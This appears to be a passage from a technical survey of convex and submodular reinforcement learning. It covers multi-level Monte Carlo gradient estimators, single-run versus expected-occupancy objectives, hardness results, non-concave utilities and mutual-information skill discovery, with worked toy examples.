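The error here halves each time the batch doubles. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ganesh and Aggarwal, 2026) shows that this happens whenever the slope of g changes smoothly, because over- and underestimates of the return then cancel to first order. A kink in the slope prevents the cancellation. For example, if g penalizes the squared shortfall from a target and the true return is exactly on target, the correct slope is zero, but every underestimate produces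 a positive slope and no overestimate produces a negative one to offset it. The bias then falls only as 1/√B for a batch of B runs. Reducing it to ε takes about 1/ε² runs per update, so earlier methods needed about 1/ε⁴ runs in total.

Ganesh and Aggarwal remove most of the bias with a multi-level Monte Carlo estimator. The agent draws a random level q, with probability 1/2 for q = 1, 1/4 for q = 2, and so on, and collects 2^q runs. Its estimate of the slope is

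slope from one run + 2^q × (slope from all 2^q runs − slope from the first half of them).

If 2^q exceeds a preset cap, the agent uses the one-run slope alone. Level q has probability 2^(−q), which cancels the factor 2^q, so on average the intermediate slopes cancel and only the slope from the largest batch remains. Each level adds an average of 2^(−q) × 2^q = 1 run. With a cap of 1,024, the estimate therefore has the bias of a 1,024-run batch but takes only about 10 runs on average.

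This estimator reduces the total to about 1/ε² when combined with natural policy gradient, which adjusts each step for how strongly the parameters affect the action probabilities. When the slope of g is smooth, an ordinary batch average achieves the same rate. The result also covers occupancy utilities in finite environments, with one return for each state-action pair, which makes the number of returns very large.

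### Comparison with linear rewards

The table gives the number of steps, episodes or runs needed for an error of ε, without logarithms or other factors. An average regret of order 1/√T corresponds to 1/ε².

| Setting | Concave utility | Linear reward | Source for the concave case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long run, smooth utility | 1/ε² | 1/ε² | Cheung |
| One long run, utility with kinks | 1/ε³ | 1/ε² | Cheung |
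| Episodes, only the noise unknown | 1/ε² | 1/ε² | Moreno and colleagues (2023) |
| Episodes, transitions unknown | 1/ε² | 1/ε² | Moreno and colleagues (2025) |
| Episodes, agent sees only its score | 1/ε⁴ | 1/ε² | Moreno and colleagues (2025) |
| Known features, fresh runs for each policy | 1/ε⁴ | 1/ε⁴ | Lin and colleagues |
| Known features, old runs reused | 1/ε², plus a policy-class error | 1/ε² | Lin and colleagues |
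| Policy gradient on several returns | 1/ε² | 1/ε² | Ganesh and Aggarwal |

The score-only row makes the gap look larger than it is, because in the linear case the agent sees the reward of every state-action pair it visits, which is much more information than a single number per episode.

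## Does it matter whether the goal is judged on one run or on the average of many?

With few exceptions, the methods so far apply F to the expected occupancy measure, which is an average over infinitely many runs. Under this average, the best explorer in the two-branch example goes left in half of its runs and has a state entropy of 0.949 nats. But each run stays on one side, so the entropy of any single run is 0.325 nats, the lowest possible.

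### Two objectives and the gap between them

Let d̂ be the discounted visit frequencies of one run, which vary between runs and have the occupancy measure d as their expectation. The expected-occupancy objective is F(E[d̂]) = F(d). The single-trial objective is E[F(d̂)], which scores each run separately and then averages the scores. The K-trial objective is between these two. It averages the visit frequencies of K independent runs, applies F to that average, and takes the expectation of the result.

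If F is concave, its tangent at d lies on or above it:

F(d̂) ≤ F(d) + ⟨∇F(d), d̂ − d⟩.

The last term averages to zero because E[d̂] = d, which leaves

E[F(d̂)] ≤ F(E[d̂]).

By Jensen's inequality, if F is a concave reward, its average over single runs is at most its value at the expected occupancy. For a convex cost the inequality reverses, so in both cases single runs do no better on average than the expected occupancy suggests. The two values are equal if F is linear, which is why standard reinforcement learning can ignore the distinction.

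In the two-branch example, if a share q of the pooled runs goes left, the state entropy of the pool is 0.325 − 0.9 [q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q)]. With one run, q is always 0 or 1, so every policy scores 0.325. With two runs and p = 0.5, the runs go opposite ways half the time. The average score is then (0.325 + 0.949)/2 = 0.637.

| Runs pooled | State entropy at p = 0.5 | Best p for imitating an expert who goes left 70% of the time |
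|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.325 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.637 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.812 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.901 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 0.944 | 0.702 |
| Infinitely many | 0.949 | 0.7 |

The last column uses the negative squared distance from the expert's occupancy measure. With K runs the objective is

−1.62 [(p − 0.7)² + p(1 − p)/K],

where the second term penalises differences between runs. On a single run, always going left is best and scores −0.146, whereas going left 70% of the time scores −0.340 on average. It is doubtful that always going left is better imitation, since the expert's own runs also average −0.340.

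Mutti and colleagues say that the number of runs makes no difference for linear constraints. That is true if the limit applies to the expected cost. But in the earlier safety example, the limit is 0.6 and a run that goes left has a cost of 0.9. If every run has to stay within the limit, the agent can never go left, and its return falls from 0.6 to zero.

### How much can the wrong objective cost?

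Suppose a designer maximises the expected-occupancy objective, but K runs of T steps each will decide the score. Mutti and colleagues bound the resulting loss by

4LT √(2S ln(4T/δ) / K)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where L limits how fast F can change. This is of order LT√(S/K). With three states, ten steps and δ = 0.1, the bound drops below 2L, the most that F can vary at all, only after about 14,000 runs.

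The bound does not need the factor T. The pooled frequencies of K runs have a total variance of at most 1/K, so their expected distance from d, summed over states, is at most √(S/K). The rest of the argument then gives a loss of at most 2L√(S/K). Neither bound applies to entropy unless it is smoothed.

An upper bound can't establish that there is any gap. Santos and colleagues therefore prove a lower bound for utilities that curve downwards at least as sharply as −(c/2)‖d‖². The tangent inequality then holds with an extra term, −(c/2)‖d̂ − d‖², whose expectation is a variance. Pooling K independent runs divides the variance by K, so

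F(d) − E[F(d̂_K)] ≥ (c/2K) Σₛ Var[d̂(s)],

where d̂_K is the average of the K runs' frequencies.

For F(d) = −‖d‖², c is 2 and the two sides are equal. In the two-branch example, each branch's frequency is either 0.9 or 0, with variance 0.81p(1 − p). The two variances add up to 1.62p(1 − p), or 0.405 at p = 0.5. A direct calculation gives the same gap, since F is −0.415 at the expected occupancy and −0.82 on every run. Pooling ten runs reduces the gap to 0.0405.

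A gap between a policy's single-run score and its score on the average of many runs doesn't always mean the designer has chosen the wrong policy. Under state entropy, all policies in this example have the same single-run score, so p = 0.5 is as good as any other choice. In the imitation example, choosing p = 0.7 for a single run gives a score 0.194 worse than the best policy's.

### When an agent needs memory

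*The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (Mutti, De Santi and Restelli, 2022) describes an agent that starts between two rooms and has just enough time to explore both. In a smaller version, a run has four steps: hall, room, hall, room. Visiting both rooms gives a state entropy of 1.040 nats, and visiting the same room twice gives 0.693. An agent that picks a room by coin toss each time it is in the hall has the best possible expected occupancy, with an entropy of 1.040. But half of its runs repeat a room, so its average single-run entropy is only 0.866. An agent that remembers where it has been can visit both rooms in every run. This also gives the best possible expected occupancy, so the two objectives don't conflict here.

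A policy that uses only the current state and the time can match any expected occupancy measure, but it can't match every distribution over whole runs. Mutti and colleagues prove that some deterministic history-dependent policy always maximises the expected entropy of a single run, while policies without memory generally can't reach that maximum. If the best action depends on how the agent reached its current state, an agent without memory may have to randomise, and will then sometimes choose wrongly.

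Often the agent needs only a clock. In the hall example, it can go left the first time and right the second without remembering earlier rooms. If the environment is deterministic and the start is fixed, the best run is a fixed sequence of actions, which an agent with a clock can replay. Memory becomes necessary when chance affects the run. If a random draw decides the first room, the agent still returns to the hall at the same time in every run, but the correct choice depends on the draw, and every policy without memory averages 0.866.

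This affects how to read the paper's experiments, because the policies without memory also had no clock. In one environment, a three-state version of the two rooms with nine steps, the advantage of memory would disappear if the other policy had a clock. The second environment was River Swim, a chain of three states in which the far end is hard to reach. Both policies were equally good at reaching it, but only the one with memory then balanced its visits to the earlier states. *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) proves that, in the discounted setting, a policy with a clock can beat every stationary policy, and a policy with memory can beat every policy that has only a clock.

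Mutti and colleagues ran three further experiments, each with 1,000 runs. They compared a deterministic history-dependent policy, optimised for single runs, with a policy that maximises the expected-occupancy objective:

| Goal | Steps | History-dependent policy | Expected-occupancy optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even exploration of three states | 6 | maximum entropy in every run | some uneven runs |
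| Avoiding bad returns when choosing between safe and risky investments | 5 | clearly better on average | cannot react to earlier outcomes |
| Matching an expert who spends 1/3 and 2/3 of the time in two states | 12 | exact match in every run | some runs miss the target |

The investment goal was to maximise the conditional value at risk (CVaR), here the average return in the worst 40% of runs. It fits the framework less well than the other two goals, because CVaR describes a distribution of returns rather than scoring the states visited in one run. For the other two, no policy could have beaten the history-dependent one on the measure used. The experiments therefore mainly demonstrate that the loss is already visible in tiny problems, rather than testing a new method.

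With several runs, the best policy depends on whether the runs can share information. *Convex Reinforcement Learning in Finite Trials* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2023) shows that runs in sequence, or parallel runs with full communication, are equivalent to a single larger run, in which case a deterministic policy with memory is optimal. In the two-branch example, the agent can go left on the first run and right on the second, scoring 0.949 instead of 0.637. If the runs are parallel and can't communicate, the best shared policy is generally random, because two copies of a deterministic policy would go the same way and score 0.325. Pass@k training, which gives a language model credit if any of k independent attempts succeeds, also uses parallel runs that can't communicate.

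### Planning over whole histories

The single-trial objective becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem if each state contains the whole history so far. Actions and transition probabilities stay the same. The reward is zero until the last step, when the agent receives F(d̂) for the completed run, so the expected total reward is E[F(d̂)]. The agent no longer needs to randomise because a problem with a fixed reward always has a deterministic optimal policy.

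Mutti and colleagues solved their three small problems this way, using dynamic programming. This becomes difficult for larger problems because there can be more than Sᵀ histories. With 3 states and 100 steps, Sᵀ is about 5 × 10⁴⁷.

If every step counts equally and F depends only on state visits, the agent doesn't need all of this information. The order of the visits is irrelevant, so it needs only its current state and the number of visits to each state. With 3 states and 100 steps, there are 5,151 possible sets of final counts, but this number grows rapidly with the number of states. Discounting makes the order matter, because each step has a different weight. Santos and colleagues replace the history with a running occupancy, a table to which the agent adds γᵗ for the state-action pair it visits at step t. This table is easier to store and update than a full history, though under discounting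 it generally has just as many possible values.

Both groups prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. Santos and colleagues' proof uses subset-sum, the problem of deciding whether some of a given list of whole numbers add up to a target. The agent passes through one state per number and chooses whether to include that number. It minimizes the squared difference between the total and the target, with weights that cancel the discounting. The minimum can be zero only if some subset adds up to the target.

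The same construction is easy to solve under the expected-occupancy objective, because the agent can randomize its choices so that the average total equals the target. Suppose the numbers are 3 and 5 and the target is 4. Including each number with probability 0.5 gives an average total of exactly 4. But the total of any single run is 0, 3, 5 or 8, so every run misses the target by at least 1.

Learning an unknown environment adds less difficulty than one might expect, if computation is free. Over N episodes, Mutti and colleagues bound the total regret by order

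w^(7/2) B^(3/2) T² S √(AN).

The bound assumes that F is a weighted sum of w known features of the visit frequencies, with weights of total size at most B. This holds trivially if the designer knows F, because F itself can be the only feature. The bound also makes the much stronger assumption that a subroutine can solve the NP-hard problem of finding the best history-dependent policy for any environment. The agent therefore needs about 1/ε² episodes of data for an average regret of ε, as with ordinary rewards, but may be unable to compute a good policy from them.

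Santos and colleagues' agent chooses each action using Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations of the current run and concentrates on the most promising ones. The agent takes the action that looks best, updates its running occupancy, and searches again. It therefore plans only for histories close to the one it is experiencing, which avoids computing a complete policy. Stopping the run after H steps adds an error of at most 8Lγᴴ, which is about 0.0002L for γ = 0.9 and H = 100.

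They used 4,000 search iterations per action and compared the result with a stationary policy that maximises the expected-occupancy objective. The table gives the average single-run cost over ten runs, so lower is better:

| Environment | Exploration: expected-occupancy optimum | Exploration: tree search | Imitation: expected-occupancy optimum | Imitation: tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test problems | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
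| Frozen Lake | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Taxi | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| MountainCar | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

In a ninth test, where the agent had to keep the largest of three costs low, tree search reduced the cost from 1.17 to 1.07. These results suggest that useful improvements are possible in modest problems despite NP-hardness. However, the method needs a simulator, and the running occupancy has an entry for every state-action pair, which is impractical in large environments.

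### Do infinitely long runs close the gap?

The difference between judging one run and judging the average of many can persist even with an infinite horizon. Santos and colleagues show this using the two-branch environment as a counterexample. Mutti and colleagues had suggested, citing Cheung's work on long-run averages, that the difference "fades away" in this setting.

Under discounting, a longer run can't average out early luck. With γ = 0.9, the first ten steps carry 65% of the weight, however long the run continues. The agent in the two-branch example also can't ever switch branches.

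Without discounting, the two objectives agree for any bounded, continuous F if the environment is unichain. Under any given stationary policy, all runs then enter the same set of recurring states, so their visit frequencies converge to the same limit. In other environments, chance can determine which set of recurring states a run enters. In the two-branch example, the long-run frequencies are (0, 1, 0) for a left run and (0, 0, 1) for a right run. With F(d) = −‖d‖², the gap between the single-trial and expected-occupancy objectives is 2p(1 − p), or 0.5 at p = 0.5. Santos and colleagues' lower bound for this setting depends on the variance across runs in the set of recurring states entered.

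A policy may have no gap even in an environment that isn't unichain. In the earlier two-room environment, where the agent can stay or move, every infinite run has the same long-run frequencies as long as the agent has some chance, however small, of leaving each room.

Santos and colleagues also added a small chance of jumping to any other state in each of their three test environments, which made them all unichain. The gap disappeared for long-run averages but remained under discounting. But the theorem concerns infinitely long runs, and noise may help little in practice. If an agent changes sides once in a million steps on average, a run of a thousand steps will almost always stay on one side.

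The distinction is older than convex reinforcement learning. Santos and colleagues trace it to a 1970 book in which Cyrus Derman pointed out that the two long-run objectives differ but gave no concrete example.

### Which objective does a designer mean?

Researchers who study several rewards at once have long called the expected-occupancy objective "scalarised expected returns" and the single-trial objective "expected scalarised returns". *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) compares a policy that averages 1.5 per step on each of two rewards with one that averages 1 on each. The first policy has better averages, but in the survey's example every one of its runs has a combined score of zero. This could happen if each run earned 3 per step on one reward and nothing on the other, and the score were the product of the two returns.

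Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, give an example suited to each objective. A company that processes many videos a day cares about average power use, throughput and delay, so it can apply its utility to the averages. A patient usually undergoes a course of treatment once, and cares about the expected utility of their own outcome, because a good average over many patients doesn't compensate them if their treatment goes badly. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) gives the similar example of a commuter who has to arrive at work on time on every trip.

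For exploration, the right objective depends on how the designer will use the visits. If an agent restarts many times and pools its data, uneven individual runs do little harm, and a K-trial objective fits best. A robot that maps a building once needs to cover it in that run. Designers often express such coverage goals as submodular functions of the run, which give less credit for states that add little to what the agent has already seen.

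The single-trial objective satisfies the independence axiom of expected utility theory, but it can't favour an even split across runs because it scores each run separately, as the two-branch example showed earlier. It is therefore not simply a more realistic version of the expected-occupancy objective. If a public agency wants to serve two districts but each run serves only one, it needs the expected-occupancy objective or one that pools several runs.

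Some designers need several objectives at once. In an example by Mertens and colleagues, an employer assigns three workers to three tasks with different levels of toxic exposure for 30 days. Harm rises steeply around a dose of 25 per day or 400 per month. Ignoring random variation, the most toxic task gives the most skilled worker a daily dose of 17.5 and the others 28 and 56, so only the most skilled worker can do it without exceeding the daily threshold. But doing that task for all 30 days would give that worker a total dose of 525, which exceeds the monthly threshold.

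An agent trained on the daily utility mostly kept workers on the tasks that suited their skills. An agent trained on the utility of each month's total rotated them, which kept everyone near 400 but sometimes exceeded the daily threshold. When the utility applied to the average monthly dose, the agent protected the two more skilled workers at the expense of the third. A policy trained on the product of all three utilities favored those two even more. Mertens and colleagues used a different learning algorithm for each objective and only three random seeds, so the objectives may not account for all the differences between the learned policies.

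## What changes when the objective is not concave?

The global guarantees for the game and for policy gradients rely on a concave F. To see what goes wrong without concavity, suppose the designer of the two-branch example wants the agent to commit to one side, with a slight preference for the right:

F = p² + 1.1(1 − p)².

In terms of occupancy, this is [d(left)² + 1.1 d(right)²]/0.81, which is convex. Always going right scores 1.1 and always going left scores 1. The slope in p is 4.2p − 2.2, which is positive for p above 0.524. Gradient ascent from p = 0.8 therefore moves to p = 1 (always left) and stops there, although the optimum is p = 0 (always right).

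Frank-Wolfe fails in the same way. At p = 0.8 the shadow reward is 1.78 on the left and 0.49 on the right, so the best response is to go left, which widens the difference. At p = 1 exploitability is zero, but this no longer shows that the policy is optimal.

Milosevic and Scherf think concavity makes little difference for deep actor-critic methods, because these find at most local optima even when F is concave. It does make a difference in small problems, since small gradient steps from p = 0.8 reach the global optimum when the objective is state entropy.

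### Why some deterministic policy is optimal

Every occupancy measure d is a weighted average of the polytope's corners v₁, v₂, and so on. If F is convex,

F(d) ≤ Σᵢ wᵢ F(vᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ F(vᵢ),

so some corner is optimal. Since the corners are the occupancy measures of deterministic policies, a fact that *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves, some deterministic policy is optimal too.

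Unlike with state entropy, some fixed reward has the same optimal set as F if the best corner is unique. In the example, a reward of 1 on the right is enough. But to choose that reward, the designer must already know which corner is best, and the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of states.

Maximising a non-concave objective is NP-hard in general, because the maximum-cut problem is a special case. Suppose the agent passes through n states in turn and in each one assigns a different node of a network to group A or group B. Let xᵢ be the probability of choosing A for node i, and let F be the sum of (xᵢ − xⱼ)² over all linked pairs of nodes. F is convex in the occupancy measure, so some deterministic policy maximises it. For a deterministic policy, F is the number of links between the two groups, so maximising F solves the maximum-cut problem.

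### Upper and lower bounds from the game

Zahavy and colleagues point out that the game against a reward player can still be solved when F is not concave. Its solution then gives bounds on the optimum instead of the optimum itself:

F(d̄) ≤ F(d\*) ≤ L(d̄, r̄),

where d̄ and r̄ are the averages of the agent's occupancy measures and of the rewards. The lower bound holds because d̄ is achievable. The upper bound holds because the sheet with slope r̄ lies on or above F everywhere, so its highest point over the polytope is at least F(d\*). At an exact solution that highest point is L(d̄, r̄). Before the game converges, a safe upper bound requires one more best response, to r̄.

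The difference between the game's value and F(d\*), called the duality gap, arises because the game maximises the lowest concave function above F. Suppose the reward player in the two-branch example places its sheets above F for all distributions over the three states, including those that no policy can produce. The lowest concave function is then 1.11p + 1.22(1 − p) on the polytope. The game correctly ends at "always right", but we learn only that the optimum is between 1.1 and 1.22.

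Restricting the sheets to the polytope would remove the gap, but computing the offsets would then be as hard as the original problem, because the offset for a reward of zero is the maximum of F over the polytope.

The mixture policy can also be much worse than its components. If both sides have weight 1, a mixture with p = 0.5 scores 0.5, while always going left and always going right each score 1. For a convex F, some policy in a mixture scores at least as high as the mixture, so the component policies are worth testing separately.

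### A non-concave goal with a global algorithm

Some non-concave goals have enough structure for an exact solution. Xia and Ma (2023), in *Global Algorithms for Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, consider an agent that wants a high average reward but dislikes fluctuations from step to step. With long-run average occupancies, the utility is

F(d) = ⟨r, d⟩ − β(⟨r², d⟩ − ⟨r, d⟩²),

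where the term in brackets is the variance of the reward. The squared return makes F convex.

Suppose β = 1 and the agent chooses at each step between a job that pays 1 and a job that pays 2.5. An agent scores 2.5 if it always takes the better job and 1 if it always takes the worse one. But if it takes the better job on a tenth of its steps and the worse job on the rest, it scores 0.95, because the extra variance outweighs the extra pay. Gradient ascent can therefore get stuck at the worse job.

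Xia and Ma use the fact that the variance is the smallest value, over all numbers y, of the average of (r − y)². For a fixed y, the problem is an ordinary one with reward r − β(r − y)². In the example, the worse job is optimal when y = 1, and the better job is optimal when y = 2.5, with a score of 2.5. The algorithm then has to search only over y, whose range splits into finitely many intervals, each with one optimal policy. It repeatedly discards policies that cannot be optimal and finds the global optimum after finitely many iterations, if the agent knows the transitions and the environment is unichain.

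The same idea applies to any convex F, because a convex function is the maximum of its tangents. The reward player now maximizes the same objective as the agent instead of opposing it, and each fixed reward gives an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. But in general the search is over reward functions with one number per state-action pair, which is much harder.

The variance of a run's total reward is a different goal because it depends on more than the occupancy measure. According to *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025), the best policy for this goal may need memory. The paper's algorithm reaches a local optimum, which is also global under a condition the paper gives.

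### Diminishing returns within a run

Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith (2026), in *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control*, survey the theory of submodular functions, which can express the coverage goals mentioned earlier. A function F on sets is submodular if, whenever A is a subset of B and v is not in B,

F(A ∪ {v}) − F(A) ≥ F(B ∪ {v}) − F(B).

The difference on each side is the marginal gain of v. For example, a robot in a corridor of six cells sees its own cell and the adjacent ones, and F counts the cells it has seen. Visiting cell 3 first reveals three cells (2, 3 and 4). Visiting it after cell 2 reveals only one new cell (4), and visiting it after cells 2 and 5 reveals none.

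Such a goal usually scores the set of states visited in one run, so the agent maximises E[F(run)], a single-trial objective. This objective is generally not a function of the expected occupancy measure. In the earlier environment with one state and two actions, tossing a coin once and repeating the chosen action gives the same expected occupancy as tossing the coin at every step. Over two steps, the first policy tries only one action, while the second tries 1.5 different actions on average.

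*Global Reinforcement Learning* (De Santi, Prajapat and Krause, 2024) shows that single-trial goals with a concave utility also fit this form. Concavity doesn't make these goals easy to optimize, because the visit frequencies of single runs do not form a convex set.

### Even a rough approximation is hard

If an agent could choose any k states, greedily adding the state with the largest marginal gain would achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value, provided that extra states never lower F. But an agent in an environment has to travel between states, and collecting small gains nearby can use up the time it needs to reach a large one.

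Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues (2023), in *Submodular Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this destroys every constant-factor guarantee. Let OPT be the best achievable value. For any γ > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can always achieve

OPT / (log OPT)^(1−γ),

unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP in only slightly more than polynomial time. As OPT grows, this fraction of the optimum goes to zero, so no algorithm can promise even 1% in every environment. The result holds even if the agent knows the environment and every transition is deterministic.

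The proof uses a problem in which a network's nodes belong to groups, and the task is to find the tree with the smallest total length that contains a node from every group. If an algorithm could always find a short walk that visits a good share of the groups, one could run it again on the groups it missed and combine the walks into a short tree. Earlier work had shown that finding such a tree is hard.

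### Rewarding marginal gains

Prajapat and colleagues' algorithm, SubPO, is a policy gradient method that uses marginal gains as rewards. If the robot visits cells 2, 3, 4 and 5 in turn, its gains are 3, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to the six cells it has seen. The gradient is

E[ Σᵢ ∇ ln π(aᵢ | sᵢ) · ( Σ_{j ≥ i} gain(s_{j+1}) − b ) ],

where gain(s_{j+1}) is the marginal gain of the next state given the run so far, and b is a baseline that depends only on the past and reduces noise. Each action gets credit for all later gains, so the agent can learn to cross an area with small gains. The formula is exact for any F on runs, submodular or not, but following it guarantees at most a local optimum in general.

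One guarantee applies to environments where each action leads to its own particular state with high probability, wherever the agent is. In these environments, the objective has a continuous form of diminishing returns if the policy depends only on the time step. A variant of Frank-Wolfe then achieves 1 − 1/e of the optimum, and every stationary point achieves at least half. The difficulty in the hardness proof does not arise here because the agent can go almost anywhere in one step.

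The other guarantee depends on curvature, which measures how far marginal gains can fall:

c = 1 − min (marginal gain of v) / F({v}).

The minimum is over all states v and all sets already visited. If a measurement always keeps at least 70% of the value it would have alone, c is 0.3. Prajapat and colleagues state that SubPO then achieves at least 1 − c, or 70%, of the value of any policy, including policies with memory.

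The proof compares F with an additive objective that gives a reward of F({v}) for every visit to v, regardless of what the agent has already seen. For any run, F is at most the additive total and at least (1 − c) times that total. An agent that maximises the additive total therefore achieves at least a fraction 1 − c of the optimal value of F.

The proof for SubPO relies on the claim that a stationary point of F is also a stationary point of the additive objective. The bounds do not imply this. With c = 0.5, for example, two actions could have additive slopes of 1 and 0.9 but true slopes of 0.6 and 0.8, so the additive objective would favour the first action and F the second. The guarantee holds if SubPO starts from the additive optimum and accepts only improvements in F.

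Curvature also gives no useful guarantee for plain coverage. F is defined on pairs of a state and a time step, and a second visit to the same state adds nothing, so c = 1 and the guarantee is zero.

The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. When a simulated drone had to cover areas with many gorilla nests, the additive baseline stayed over one dense area, while SubPO spread its visits. A policy without memory did as well on this task as one with memory. Memory did help in a building with two rooms, where the policy without it mostly explored one side and the policy with it learned to explore both. With coverage as the main reward, SubPO also taught a simulated car to complete a track with 13 turns and a four-legged robot to walk around. The baseline learned to stand still in both tasks, which is unsurprising because it was rewarded repeatedly for seeing the same area. These results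 show that rewarding marginal gains can train complex behaviour, but they don't show that it works better than a well-designed ordinary reward.

### A sequence of additive lower bounds

De Santi and colleagues also allow synergies, where states are worth more together than separately. For example, certain atoms may make a molecule useful only in combination. Such goals are supermodular, meaning that the gain from adding a state grows as more states are included. Any function on sets is the sum of a submodular and a supermodular function, although finding the two can be difficult.

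The semi-gradient method replaces the objective F with an ordinary reward, called a semi-gradient, whose total over any run never exceeds that run's score under F and equals it for the current run. For a submodular F, the agent lists the state-time pairs of its current run first and all other pairs afterwards. Each pair's reward is the amount it adds to F when joined to the pairs listed before it.

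Suppose the corridor robot starts in cell 3 and has two moves. Its current run visits cells 3, 2 and 1 and sees four cells. These visits get rewards of 3, 1 and 0, respectively. If the next entries in the list are cell 4 at the first move and cell 5 at the second, each gets a reward of 1, and all remaining entries get 0. The best run under this reward visits cells 3, 4 and 5. Its total reward is 5, which equals the number of cells it sees.

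The order of the other pairs matters. If cell 4 at the second move comes first among them, it gets the credit for cell 5. The run 3, 4, 5 then totals only 4, no better than the current run, so the robot may not find it.

In a deterministic environment, the score never falls from one iteration to the next. The new run's score is at least its total under the semi-gradient. That total is at least the old run's total, which equals the old run's score. In a random environment, the method averages the semi-gradients of many runs, and this average is no longer exact for the current policy, so the score can fall.

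For a submodular F that never decreases when states are added, one iteration achieves at least 1 − c of the optimum, the same fraction as the additive baseline. For synergies, let k be the supermodular curvature, the largest share of a state's marginal gain that comes from its interaction with other states. One iteration then achieves at least

(1 − 3k + k²)/(1 − k)

of the optimum. A state worth 1 alone and up to 1.25 in company gives k = 0.2 and a guarantee of 55%. Above k ≈ 0.38 the formula is negative and guarantees nothing. Part of this loss is unavoidable. For sums of submodular and supermodular goals, De Santi and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fraction above 1 − k in general, unless P = NP.

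The experiments used grids with 400 states, and the agent knew the transitions and F. When choosing where to take noisy measurements, the method performed about as well as SubPO and came close to the best policy with memory. It also clearly beat the additive baseline on two objectives that don't meet the curvature conditions: a mixture of coverage and synergies, and coverage with unsafe areas.

### Recent work and the goals that still lack a guarantee

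In *Scalable Submodular Policy Optimization via Pruned Submodularity Graph*, Anand, Banerjee and Ali (2025) remove redundant states from each run before computing SubPO's gradient. They discard a state if it adds little once the agent has visited another state that is hard to replace. They report higher rewards than the baselines, but the hardness result still applies.

A stronger guarantee is possible when returns diminish across a team instead of over time. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Reward* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) considers drones that move independently and earn nothing extra for seeing the same object at the same moment. The algorithm trains the drones one at a time, rewarding each for what it adds to those already trained. The team achieves at least half of the best possible return if the transitions are known. If they are unknown, the regret relative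 to that half grows as √T over T episodes. This result doesn't contradict the hardness of coverage within a run, because the reward still adds up over time and a drone can earn credit for the same object at every step.

For general differentiable utilities of the expected occupancy, the usual guarantee is still only convergence to a stationary point. Lu and colleagues' proof for general utilities and Lin and colleagues' global bounds both assume concavity. Without it, moving towards the optimum can lower F at first. In the two-branch example, going from p = 0.8 to p = 0.7 lowers the score from 0.68 to 0.59. Liu and colleagues' robust method doesn't solve this problem, because it handles non-concavity only in the utility's uncertain parameters. Mutual information between skills and states, a common goal in skill discovery, is another non-concave case.

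Among goals for single runs, there is no useful general guarantee for plain coverage, strong synergies, or goals that an extra visit can make worse, such as coverage with unsafe areas. State entropy within a run is in this last group. Prajapat and colleagues and De Santi and colleagues both list it as submodular, which is correct if one divides visit counts by the full length of the run. But once a state has taken up about 37% of the steps, further visits to it lower the entropy sum.

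## Which skills does maximising mutual information find?

In unsupervised skill discovery, an agent learns several policies without any reward before it receives its tasks, in the hope that one will suit a later task or be a good starting point for learning it. Each policy, called a skill, has a label z. Together the skills form a mixture policy that picks label z with probability p(z). The usual aim is for the states the agent visits to reveal which skill it is following. Mutual information, I(S;Z), measures how much a visited state reduces uncertainty about the label. This objective is not concave, but its maximisers have a clear geometry.

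### From mutual information to a reward

Let d_z be the state occupancy of skill z, and let d̄ be the average over skills, Σ p(z) d_z. By definition,

I(S;Z) = Σ_z p(z) Σₛ d_z(s) [ln p(z | s) − ln p(z)].

Bayes' rule gives p(z | s) = p(z) d_z(s)/d̄(s), so the bracket equals ln(d_z(s)/d̄(s)) and

I(S;Z) = Σ_z p(z) KL(d_z ‖ d̄).

Mutual information is therefore the average divergence of the skills from their mean, the same quantity that measured diversity among parallel agents earlier.

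*Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) uses the bracket as a reward. Its method, DIAYN, gives skill z a reward of ln p(z | s) − ln p(z) in state s. Zahavy and colleagues show that this is the shadow reward of mutual information, up to the factor p(z). Changing d_z also changes the mean d̄, but that effect cancels the constant from differentiating the logarithm.

Suppose the two-branch example has two equally likely skills, one going left 80% of the time and the other 20%. The first skill's reward is ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 on the left and ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 on the right, so its best response is always to go left. Likewise, the other skill's best response is always to go right. With both changes, mutual information rises from 0.17 nats to 0.9 ln 2 ≈ 0.62 nats. If the skills start out identical, however, the reward is zero everywhere and does not favour separating them.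 In practice, small random differences between them are enough to start the separation.

DIAYN estimates p(z | s) with a neural network, the discriminator, and adds a bonus for random action choices. On a simulated two-legged runner, it found skills for running forwards and backwards, flipping and falling over. On several benchmarks, one of the skills solved the task, although the agent had never received the task's reward. DIAYN keeps p(z) uniform. An earlier method, variational intrinsic control, learned p(z) instead and soon sampled only a handful of skills, because most of the training went to skills that were already distinctive.

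### The same quantity, minimised and maximised

Suppose there are two equally likely labels, one for an agent and one for an expert whose behaviour is fixed. Mutual information then equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their occupancy measures. The imitation method GAIL minimises this divergence, and Zahavy and colleagues point out that DIAYN maximises a quantity of the same form. Both quantities are convex in the occupancy measures because KL divergence is jointly convex in its two arguments, so GAIL's minimisation is a convex reinforcement learning problem and DIAYN's maximisation is not.

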